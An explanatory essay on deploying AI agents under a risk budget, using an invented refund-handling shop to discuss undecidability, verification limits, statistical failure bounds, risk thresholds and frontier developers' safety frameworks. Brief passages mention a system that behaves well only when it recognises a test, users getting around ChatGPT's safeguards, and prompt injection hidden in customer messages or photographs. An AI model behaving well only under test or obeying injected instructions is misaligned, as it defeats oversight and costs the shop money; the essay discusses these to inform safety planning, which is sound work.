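# Deploying AI systems under a risk budget when correctness cannot be proved

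## Why correctness cannot be proved in general, and what can be promised instead

A risk budget is a stated limit on the harm, or the probability of harm, from a deployment over a stated period. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where nobody can rule out every accident and regulators instead limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. Nobody can rule out every failure of a modern AI system either, because its behaviour comes from training on examples and an engineer cannot read through it, as they might read ordinary code, to confirm that it will always do the right thing. An organisation that uses such a system can still limit how often it fails, how much harm each failure does and how long failures go unnoticed.

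Take an invented online shop that hands its refund decisions to an AI agent, here a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that can look up orders and send payments. The shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month. For each one the agent reads the customer's message and photographs, checks the order, and pays or refuses. No single refund may exceed $200. The harm that worries the shop is an undeserved refund, meaning one to which its returns policy did not entitle the customer. (Refusing a customer who deserved the money is a harm too, and would need a limit of its own.)

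A system is semantically correct if its outputs mean and do what its owner intended. A payment instruction with a valid order number and an amount in dollars has the right form, but it is semantically correct only if the customer deserved the refund. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a system meets a written specification. The shop's payment code is short and conventional, so an engineer could prove that it never pays more than $200, whatever the language model outputs. No such proof can show that every customer deserved the money, because the software has no access to the parcel to check whether a vase arrived broken.

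The failure rate is the probability that one use of the system causes a defined harm, which here means that one request ends in an undeserved refund. Any claim about this rate holds only for an operating domain, the inputs, users and conditions the claim covers, such as written requests in English about orders from the past 90 days. If the shop's risk budget allows 100 undeserved refunds a month, then at 10,000 requests a month the failure rate must average no more than 1%. The cap limits the loss from those 100 refunds to $20,000. The residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, here from undeserved refunds that get past the cap, the human checks and any other safeguards.

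### What no algorithm can decide

One reason to settle for a risk budget instead of a proof of correctness is a theorem about computation that predates AI. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

The proof shows that any such algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this. Suppose a checker could tell, for any refund program, whether it would ever pay an undeserved refund. To learn whether some other program stops, we could write a refund program that first runs that program to the end and then pays an undeserved refund. The refund program would pay it if and only if the program inside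 it stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

The theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its text. A tool can easily establish that a program has fewer than 100 lines, or that it stops within five steps. Someone who can judge each refund and keeps trying inputs will eventually find a failure if there is one, but no general method can confirm that there are none.

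A neural network with a fixed size always finishes its calculation, so the halting problem does not arise, but checking the network can still take too long. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which is easy to check. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple linear properties of such networks is NP-complete. Unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, every method that always gives the right answer will take impossibly long on some large networks.

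### Agarwal's trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines these results with a limit on testing. In the paper, a system is aligned if it behaves as intended within a stated tolerance. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system. Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all three properties over an unlimited range of inputs, although it can have any two. Exact solvers are sound and complete for linear specifications on bounded networks, but their running time can grow exponentially. Faster tools are incomplete and certify behaviour only over a limited region of inputs. Checking a benchmark score against a pass mark is quick but unsound, because a system can pass and still misbehave on inputs outside the benchmark.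 Agarwal places all current alignment evaluations in this last category.

In the paper's worked example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the system outputs 1 if the input exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no input in that range gets identical results from both, so to stay sound it must reject both. More tests reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because n test points always leave at least one gap of width 1/(n + 1) or more. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds falls in the middle of that gap, the verifier wrongly rejects aligned systems over a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. For example, with nine tests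 at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the verifier cannot certify any system whose threshold lies between 0 and 0.05.

This proves less than it seems to, because the verifier knows that the boundary is at 0.05 and can test that input. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05, so this one test settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. Agarwal's general bound holds because the proof places the boundary after the verifier has chosen its tests. Testing can still miss failures in more complex systems. A refund agent might behave correctly except when a message contains one particular phrase, and no practical number of test messages will reliably include a phrase that nobody thought of.

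Agarwal also ran an experiment on a network with two inputs, 32 hidden ReLU units and one output. The safety property was that the output should be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal tried to verify this on ten nested boxes covering between 4% and 100% of that region, using interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network layer by layer to compute a guaranteed lower limit on the output. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. For the full region, its guaranteed lower limit was 0.0002, compared with the required 0.5.

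The shortfall is more likely due to the crude method than to the gap that the limit on testing guarantees, which is how Agarwal explains it. Interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other, so if x lies between 0 and 1, it places x − x between −1 and 1, even though the answer is always 0. This overestimate grows with the size of the input box. An exact method would have had little trouble with this network, since its 32 units divide the square of inputs along at most 32 lines, giving at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. The trained network also reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of points, so the property may be false in places, in which case no sound verifier should certify the whole region.

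### How far the impossibility results reach

This rules out a universal verifier, one that gives the right verdict on every system. Rice's theorem does not prevent engineers from proving properties of individual programs, which they do regularly, often by writing the program so that the proof is easy.

The theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited memory. A deployed language model takes in a limited amount of text at once and calculates with finite precision, and Agarwal concedes that the theorem does not cover such a model. One could in principle test every input, but a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different messages of 1,000 fragments each, which is too many to test. The exemption is weaker for agents. As McCann (2026) points out in *The Two Boundaries*, developers write agents in general-purpose programming languages, for which the behaviour of arbitrary programs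 is undecidable, so an agent that is free to write and run its own code raises the problem of undecidability again.

The statistical half of the trilemma has a bigger gap in its proof. The proof counts how many inputs a fast verifier can try, and assumes that the verifier has no other information about the system. But a verifier that reads the weights, the numbers set inside the network by training, can reason about infinitely many inputs at once. Interval bound propagation does this, and in Agarwal's own experiment it certified a continuous region without trying any point in it. So the theorem applies to people who test a system from outside, including any company that rents its model from a vendor and never sees the weights. For people who have the weights, the obstacle is the size of the networks. Agarwal leaves open how strong a guarantee a sound and fast verifier could reach for today's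 language models.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that exhaustive search can settle the safety of any one fixed, finite system, but the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Chess, for example, is finite and every position has a right answer, yet no computer could search all of the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. Certifying a property across all finite configurations at once is again undecidable.

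The same paper also models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. Under some technical conditions, chiefly that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step will leave its safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate goes beyond this theorem, because it concerns programs already known to be safe, while the theorem covers programs of unknown safety. In the paper's own example, "safe" means giving an answer on every input, and the rule removes every answer but one. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts a change is right about every program known to be safe. A more modest lesson does apply to the refund agent. Evidence about one version of its model does not automatically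 hold for the next, so it needs to be checked again after a vendor's update.

In a third paper, *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verification gets harder as systems become more capable. Yao proves that deciding whether a system's error rate is below a given limit is coNP-complete, about as hard as checking that a logical formula has no exceptions. The proof hides one bad input among 2ᵐ, where m measures how expressive the system is, and it applies to limits up to roughly 2⁻ᵐ. That range shrinks as m grows, so for sufficiently complex systems it excludes the tolerances of high-stakes applications, such as one in a billion, which Yao places inside it. One in a billion is about 2⁻³⁰, so the theorem no longer covers it once m is well above 30, and when m is 30 a computer can try all billion inputs. A limit of 1% is much further outside the range, and a few hundred randomly chosen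 requests, all handled correctly, are decent evidence that an agent meets it. Yao also calculates that safe systems are a vanishing fraction of all possible ones, but the calculation assumes that exactly one behaviour is safe, and training does not pick systems at random.

### The case for proof, and what proof now covers

If the theorems leave room for proofs about particular systems, developers could be required to supply them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for such a requirement for powerful systems and those used where safety is critical, starting from the weakness of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Tests also support conclusions only about conditions like those tested. A million trouble-free miles justify some confidence in a self-driving car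 on the same roads, but human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around it once they are used to it. A system that can recognise a test may also behave well only during tests. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it does, provided that the world behaves as modelled. For the refund agent, the guarantee would depend mostly on the accuracy of the world model, which would have to cover customers, couriers and how vases break. *The Singapore Consensus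 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this line of work among its priorities. It illustrates where the work is likely to succeed by noting that a physicist can usually program a rocket's steering, but not the image processing by which they recognise their own mother. Enforcing the $200 cap is more like steering the rocket, while judging from a photograph whether the vase broke in the post is more like recognising a face.

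Formal verification of software has progressed quickly in 2026. The standard example of the effort it used to take is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof of correctness took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, which a separate program called Rocq checked, according to РБК-Украина's Russian-language news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. The work uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

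The guarantees are narrow and precisely defined. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes them as covering 239 entry points to those libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, inside a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits without a crash or a memory error. The proof does not cover whether the program computes what its users want.

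Some proofs show more than the absence of crashes. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes using AI provers to establish that production cryptographic code is correct. Apple has published proofs that its implementations of two quantum-secure algorithms match the federal standards that define them.

### Why the specification remains the obstacle

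Apple's engineers had a published standard to prove against. The shop's returns policy was written for human readers, and no theorem prover can start from phrases like "damaged on arrival".

An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much a written rule helps a model find bugs. Researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it should have followed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model, using informal correctness proofs, found all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule and eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. When the model instead reviewed the code as an agent, it found 20 with the rule and 11 without it. A careful reader could in principle reconstruct the rules of these well-made programs, but a refund policy leaves far more unstated.

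An AI system can also write the specification, but someone then has to check that it means what people intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence that it often does not. When leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software, the results scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on agreement with the actual code. In another case, researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false step to translate into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The tool declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and since anything follows from an impossible premise, the false step became provable. Similarly, the shop could get a valid proof that its agent never pays an undeserved refund, but from a specification that defines "undeserved" as "marked as undeserved by the agent".

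Proofs also depend on software that nobody has proved correct. *log who watches the watchers* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with generated inputs, which exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. Such errors can be fixed one by one, but the gap between a rule and what people meant by it is harder to close.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can close that gap. The formal argument is weak because it relies on the premise that anything outside a specification holds information the specification lacks, and a rule like "never pay more than $200" is a counterexample. Young's medical example is better. A triage system told to minimise harm must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, and perfect predictions of every outcome would not settle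 which choice does less harm. Refunds raise the same question on a smaller scale whenever two experienced employees look at the same photograph and disagree.

### Four promises that remain available

Employees can judge individual requests even if they cannot write down what "deserved" means. The shop can have them label a sample and use those labels to calculate a statistical bound on the failure rate. In the trilemma's terms, the shop then accepts a small chance of certifying a bad system. This method also treats the employees' verdicts as the truth, so a forged photograph that fools them will distort the bound. Three of the four promises depend on such labels.

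A bound on average failure is the easiest guarantee to obtain. For example, a shop that uses AI to handle refund requests might promise that, on average, no more than 1% of requests will end in an undeserved refund. Conformal risk control can provide this kind of guarantee by using labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps expected loss below a chosen limit. It assumes that the labelled examples and future requests are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The average is taken over possible labelled samples as well as future requests, so a shop with an unlucky sample may exceed 1% for as long as it uses the threshold. Failures can also be concentrated in one kind of product, even when the average stays within the limit.

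Most managers would rather have a claim about their own agent, such as that its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The confidence level is how often a statistical method gives a true bound over repeated use, so up to one in 20 such claims may be false. The claim assumes that the tested requests are an independent random sample from the operating domain, that the agent in use is the one the shop tested, and that the shop fixed the number of tests in advance. Stopping the tests once the results look good invalidates the 95% confidence level. So does distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it meets in use. For example, once fraudsters learn which story gets money out of the agent, last month's sample may no longer represent the requests it receives.

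The shop can respond to that by continuing to measure. E-processes, which are running measures of evidence that can be checked at any time without raising the false-alarm probability above its limit, provide a bound that holds at every moment of use. The shop can therefore look at the results after every audited request, and the 95% confidence level applies to all of those looks together. It no longer has to fix the number of audits beforehand or assume that this month's requests resemble last month's. It must still choose requests for audit by a random rule that neither the agent nor the customers can predict, and reach a reliable verdict on each one. The bound covers failures only up to the latest verdict, so if a fraudulent claim takes six weeks to discover, the bound is six weeks out of date. It can be used as a forecast only if the failure rate stays roughly the same.

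A cap on consequences requires no estimate of the failure rate. McCann explains that Rice's theorem is no obstacle to such a cap, because the check inspects each action the program declares before it is carried out and doesn't need to predict what the program will do. Comparing a requested payment with $200 is easy, and an engineer can formally verify the code that does it. The cap works only if every payment passes through the check, the agent has no other way to spend the shop's money, and the harm is of a kind the cap measures, which an insulting reply to a customer is not. A limit on single refunds can still allow large losses, since 10,000 payments of $200 in a month come to $2 million. The shop therefore also needs a limit on the total, which a spending ledger can enforce. Even with both limits, an agent could spend all the money it is allowed on undeserved refunds, because neither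 limit checks whether a refund is deserved.

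## Deciding how much harm to accept

All four promises need a number that no test can supply: how much harm the shop is willing to accept.

Suppose the shop has grown into a large retailer that sells laptops and furniture as well as vases. It now receives 1,000,000 refund requests a year. Many of its goods cost more than $200, so it has raised the cap on single refunds, and an undeserved refund now costs it $400 on average. At the old failure rate of 1%, it would pay 10,000 undeserved refunds a year and lose $4 million. Its directors decide to accept a loss of $200,000 a year, which allows 500 undeserved refunds, or 5 in every 10,000 requests.

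If a system handles N requests a year, fails at a rate p, and each failure loses L on average, the expected yearly loss is N × p × L. This stays within a budget B if p is at most B / (N × L). For the shop, the limit is 200,000 / (1,000,000 × 400) = 0.0005.

### Writing a limit that someone can check

The directors' decision is usable only if an auditor could later tell whether the agent kept to it. The shop might write it like this:

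> The refund agent may cause an expected loss of at most $200,000 per calendar year through undeserved refunds. At 1,000,000 requests and $400 per undeserved refund, this allows a failure rate of 5 in 10,000. The limit covers written requests in English about orders from the past 90 days. A refund is undeserved if a senior employee who has seen the whole file finds that the returns policy did not entitle the customer to it. The finance director accepts this risk for the company.

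Each part prevents an evasion or misunderstanding. Without the severity, an agent could stay within 500 undeserved refunds and still lose $1 million by making them all on $2,000 laptops. Without the period, nobody could tell when 500 is too many. A yearly limit still lets the agent use up the whole budget in one bad week, so the shop may want a monthly limit too. Stating the operating domain lets staff know that the claim doesn't cover requests by telephone, for example. The statement names the finance director because somebody must have the authority to switch the agent off and must answer for it if they don't.

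The shop should also decide how the permitted failure rate changes as business grows. If requests double and the failure rate stays at 5 in 10,000, the expected loss doubles to $400,000. Here the limit is the dollar total, so the permitted rate would fall to 2.5 in 10,000.

The directors have chosen to limit the expected loss, so an agent with a true failure rate of 5 in 10,000 meets their limit even though it will make more than 500 mistakes in some years. If its failures are independent, the yearly count will typically vary by about 22 either side of 500 and will exceed 500 in almost half of all years. A year with 520 mistakes would not be unusual. A shop that wanted a 95% chance of staying at or below 500 would need a rate of about 4.65 in 10,000, or lower still if failures come in clusters, as they do when a gang of fraudsters shares a trick.

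### Fixed probabilities

None of this explains why the limit should be $200,000 rather than half or twice as much. Older industries choose limits in several ways, and the simplest is to set a maximum probability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give two examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

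A company that has already built a product has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable, and setting a numerical risk limit in advance makes that harder. Koessler and colleagues add that measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, helps a company spend its safety money consistently across different dangers. A risk limit also leaves engineers free to choose the cheapest safeguards that meet it.

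The drawback is that the limit is only as good as the estimate people compare with it. A company that can't change the limit can still bias the estimate downward. The shop can base its estimate on years of refund records, but nobody has a comparable record of terrorists using AI models to build weapons. The unit also matters, because a limit on the rate of failure allows more failures as use grows. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year should expect one failure every ten years. If it flew ten times as much, it should expect one every year at the same rate.

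### Curves of frequency against severity

The expected loss is the same for 500 losses of $400 a year, one loss of $200,000 a year, and one loss of $20 million a century, although the last might bankrupt the shop. A limit on expected loss therefore needs a second limit based on what the organisation could survive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions a technique for this called risk-bearing capacity, which sets the limit at what an organisation can absorb without endangering its stability.

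When the harm is deaths, regulators often use an F/N diagram, which plots F, the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N. A plant passes if its curve stays below the regulator's line. For example, a line might allow accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more once in 10,000 years. If the line continues at the same slope, it allows about as many deaths per year, on average, from accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people as from those that kill between 100 and 1,000. A regulator who thinks one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths can draw a steeper line, allowing accidents with 100 or more deaths only once in 100,000 years.

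The curve makes people consider rare disasters separately, which they can avoid doing with a single average. But the accidents at its right-hand end may never have happened, so the estimates there come from models and expert judgement. The curve also works only for harms that can be counted, and Ziosi and colleagues note that harms such as discrimination are hard to express in these terms at all.

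### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed risk limit gives operators no reason to improve once they have met it. The British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, is meant to correct this. Operators must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. In practice, regulators often apply the rule between two fixed limits. They reject risks above the upper limit regardless of the cost of reducing them, and require no further safeguards for risks below the lower one.

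Suppose a tool that detects forged photographs would save the shop $40,000 a year by preventing 100 undeserved refunds. If the tool costs $30,000 a year, the shop should buy it under any rule. If it costs $60,000, the shop would lose $20,000 a year by buying it, but ALARP would probably still require it, because one and a half times the benefit is hardly gross disproportion. This would be silly for a shop that is protecting its own money. The rule makes more sense when an operator pays for the safeguards and other people suffer the accidents, because it gives those people's interests extra weight.

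Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues say that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. Vagueness seems the strongest of these objections for AI. With an established technology, inspectors know what a well-run plant does and can ask why another plant doesn't do the same. There is much less agreement about what a well-run deployment of AI agents looks like.

### Comparison with people

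The shop's directors may prefer to ask whether the agent does better than the staff it replaces. European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. This kind of comparison is easy to explain and avoids holding machines to a standard that nobody has met.

It can also be too lenient. If the shop's staff wrongly paid 10 in 10,000 requests, an agent that matched them would lose $400,000 a year, twice the limit. The shop also may not know how well its staff did. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that organisations often lack correct answers to judge either system by, especially when everybody treats the old process as safe by convention. They propose a framework for comparing the two without such answers. Such a comparison can show that the agent behaves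 differently from the staff, but somebody still has to find out who was right when the two disagree about a broken vase.

Average failure rates also leave out how the failures arise. Unlike human employees, copies of the agent all have the same blind spots, so a customer who finds a story that fools one copy can use or sell that story thousands of times.

### Marginal risk

Comparing a system with staff is one way to measure marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the system and the risk in some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists other baselines, including the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. According to the paper, marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk.

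Judging a model by the harm it adds beyond existing tools is appealing in arguments about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If such a model only repeats what cheap tools already do, blocking it achieves little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well behind. It concedes that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

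When the baseline is always the previous version, small increases in risk can add up. If the shop lets each new version of its agent add at most 1 in 10,000 to the failure rate, five updates could all pass and still raise the rate from 5 to 10 in 10,000. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same danger across the AI industry as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

Competitors make an even worse baseline. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some developers' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, an example similar to one in the forum discussion *marginal risk is bs*. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 99.2%. If one developer dropped out, it would still be 96%. Each can therefore truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage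 points to the risk, and all three can use that claim to justify continuing.

A fixed baseline removes much of the problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting how many percentage points a system may add to the probability of a stated harm. If the baseline stays fixed, small increases eventually add up to more than the limit allows.

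For the refund agent, a fixed yearly total is the best choice because the harm is lost money, the shop can estimate it, and the directors know how much they can afford to lose. The staff's record is still a useful check, since the agent could stay within its budget and still do worse than the people it replaced. The choice is much less clear for harms that nobody can estimate well.

### Levy and Perl's proposal

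Every method requires someone to set a number for acceptable risk. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that engineers should not be the ones to set it. They observe that the EU's AI Act and the main American and international frameworks all rely on some notion of acceptable risk, but none gives it a value. They propose a two-stage remedy.

In stage one, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of variation in the inputs, ε, within which the system must behave consistently. For a car's camera, ε might cover glare and scratches on the lens. In stage two, the developer tests the system by sampling and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The scheme uses a test called RoMA, which makes small random changes to inputs. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than δ. The tester doesn't need the model's weights, and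 anyone who repeats the test with the same δ and ε can confirm or refute the certificate. A material update to the system requires a new test.

Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit. Some drivers who keep to the limit still have accidents, and society has accepted this because people want to get around. Engineering can't determine how to make that trade-off. Under their scheme, the authority would have to make the trade-off openly before deployment, and the people affected could contest it.

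Separating the two stages is a good idea, but Levy and Perl's worked example shows how easily they can conflict. The example applies aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour to automatic emergency braking. Levy and Perl mention that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples they need. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, this gives ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take over 70,000 years to test at a million images a second. The limit is also per hour, while the test measures failures per image, and a camera takes thousands of images an hour. Other statistical methods need far fewer samples, but an authority that picks δ without checking what developers can measure may set a rule that no system can pass.

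The shop's limit of 5 in 10,000 is much easier to test. Its problem with the scheme would be fraud, because RoMA covers only random failures, not deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl acknowledge this, and also that a certificate lapses when conditions move outside the tested range. They also note that no major jurisdiction has yet set a δ for AI, and call for public deliberation to set some. Aviation had decades of accidents and expert argument to draw on, but AI in emergency triage, for example, has no such history.

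### What frontier developers do instead

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models mostly set capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards when a model has them. Koessler and colleagues think this is reasonable for now, because testers can measure what a model can do far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base day-to-day decisions mainly on whether a model has those capabilities. They found that companies tended to skip the first step and consider only whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, not how likely that was.

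A capability threshold lets a company act before anyone can calculate the probability of harm. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. But the threshold does not measure how much risk remains with the stricter security in place, which is what a risk budget would limit.

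OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, comes closer to a budget. It classes a harm as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also sorts models into tiers. In cybersecurity, a tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For biological and chemical weapons, a tier 2 model can give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline of the kind needed to measure marginal risk.

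OpenAI writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for most of these dangers, but its framework sets no maximum probability. A model may go ahead if its residual risk is "within acceptable levels", and OpenAI decides whether the model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The framework specifies the harm and its severity but, unlike the shop's written limit, gives no rate or period. An outsider could tell that a catastrophe had happened, but not whether OpenAI had been running a greater risk than it had agreed to.

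The definition of severe harm differs between documents. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an accident that killed 60 people would not count under it but would under another document. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

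*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from older high-risk industries. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. xAI names a harm of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but does not define a tolerance for loss of control over its models. None of the 12 developers combined severity with probability or explained how it had arrived at its tolerance.

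These scores measure what companies have written down, and a developer may be more careful in private than in public. Stelling and colleagues also chose an ideal they call aspirational, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. But the finding that matters most for a risk budget, that no company states a probability, doesn't depend on the weights.

European rules leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers of the most advanced models can do to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though they may use a label such as "moderate". They must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached,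 and explain why their use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin, for example in case testers have missed some of what the model can do. If the risk is not acceptable, they may not proceed until they have reduced it. When they do proceed, they must tell the EU's AI Office why, and what would invalidate their reasons.

Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. The think tank CSET considers it critical that they define their criteria beforehand, so that they can't loosen them as a release date approaches. This constrains developers, but they can still set a generous limit. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) go further and propose defining the tiers by expected harm, with the response to each agreed in advance. This would bring developers' limits much closer to the shop's, if developers could estimate the harm.

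### Whose risk is it?

The finance director accepts the risk of undeserved refunds on behalf of the company that will pay for them. The $200,000 budget leaves out wrongful refusals, which cost the shop little but the customer a lot. It also makes them more likely, because the easiest way to pay fewer undeserved refunds is to refuse more people. The mismatch between who accepts a risk and who bears it is even greater with frontier models. A developer's managers decide what chance of a catastrophe is tolerable, but most of the people who would die in one have never heard of those managers.

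Levy and Perl's speed limit example obscures this difficulty because most people whom traffic endangers also drive or ride in cars, and they can vote for politicians who will change the limit. Someone in another country who might die in an attack that an American company's model made easier may not use the model, and cannot vote for the politicians who regulate the company.

Koessler and colleagues list consent among the possible criteria for accepting a risk. Consent works for a patient who agrees to an operation, but it can't work for dangers to the whole public, because a single person's refusal could block a deployment. Even a customer who clicks "I agree" to get a refund has given little real consent.

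A more practical answer is to let a public authority set the limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define such limits. Regulators can also consult the public first, as America's nuclear regulator has done. But they answer to one country's voters and depend on the developers for much of what they know about the models.

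An authority can also protect particular groups. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where they endanger people in schools, hospitals and prisons. The shop could similarly set a separate limit on wrongful refusals and check that they don't fall mainly on customers who write poor English. Without such limits, a cap on total harm permits unfair trades between groups. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle under which an added risk may be acceptable if an equal or larger reduction has occurred elsewhere, but the people who bear the added risk may not benefit from that reduction.

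Compensation would solve much of the shop's problem, because it can later pay a customer it wrongly refused, with something extra for the trouble. But compensation can't help people who have died, and no developer could pay for a large enough disaster.

None of these replies fully answers the objection, but neither does declining to set a limit. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company that states no tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders will find it difficult to scrutinise. If the shop published its limit on wrongful refusals, customers who found it too high could complain or buy their vases elsewhere. People endangered by a frontier model can't escape the risk by switching companies, so they have a stronger claim to a limit set by someone other than the developer.

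## Dividing the risk budget among parts of a system

The shop's limit of 5 undeserved refunds in 10,000 requests applies to the whole agent. The engineers who maintain its parts need a limit for each part, because they can't judge from the overall limit whether, say, the code that looks up orders is good enough.

The shop might allot 3 of the 5 to ordinary errors, such as misreading a date, and 1 to attacks, such as prompt injection, in which a customer hides instructions to the agent in a message or photograph. It could keep the last 1 in reserve for unforeseen causes and for mistakes in estimating the other two. At 1,000,000 requests a year, these shares allow 300, 100 and 100 undeserved refunds.

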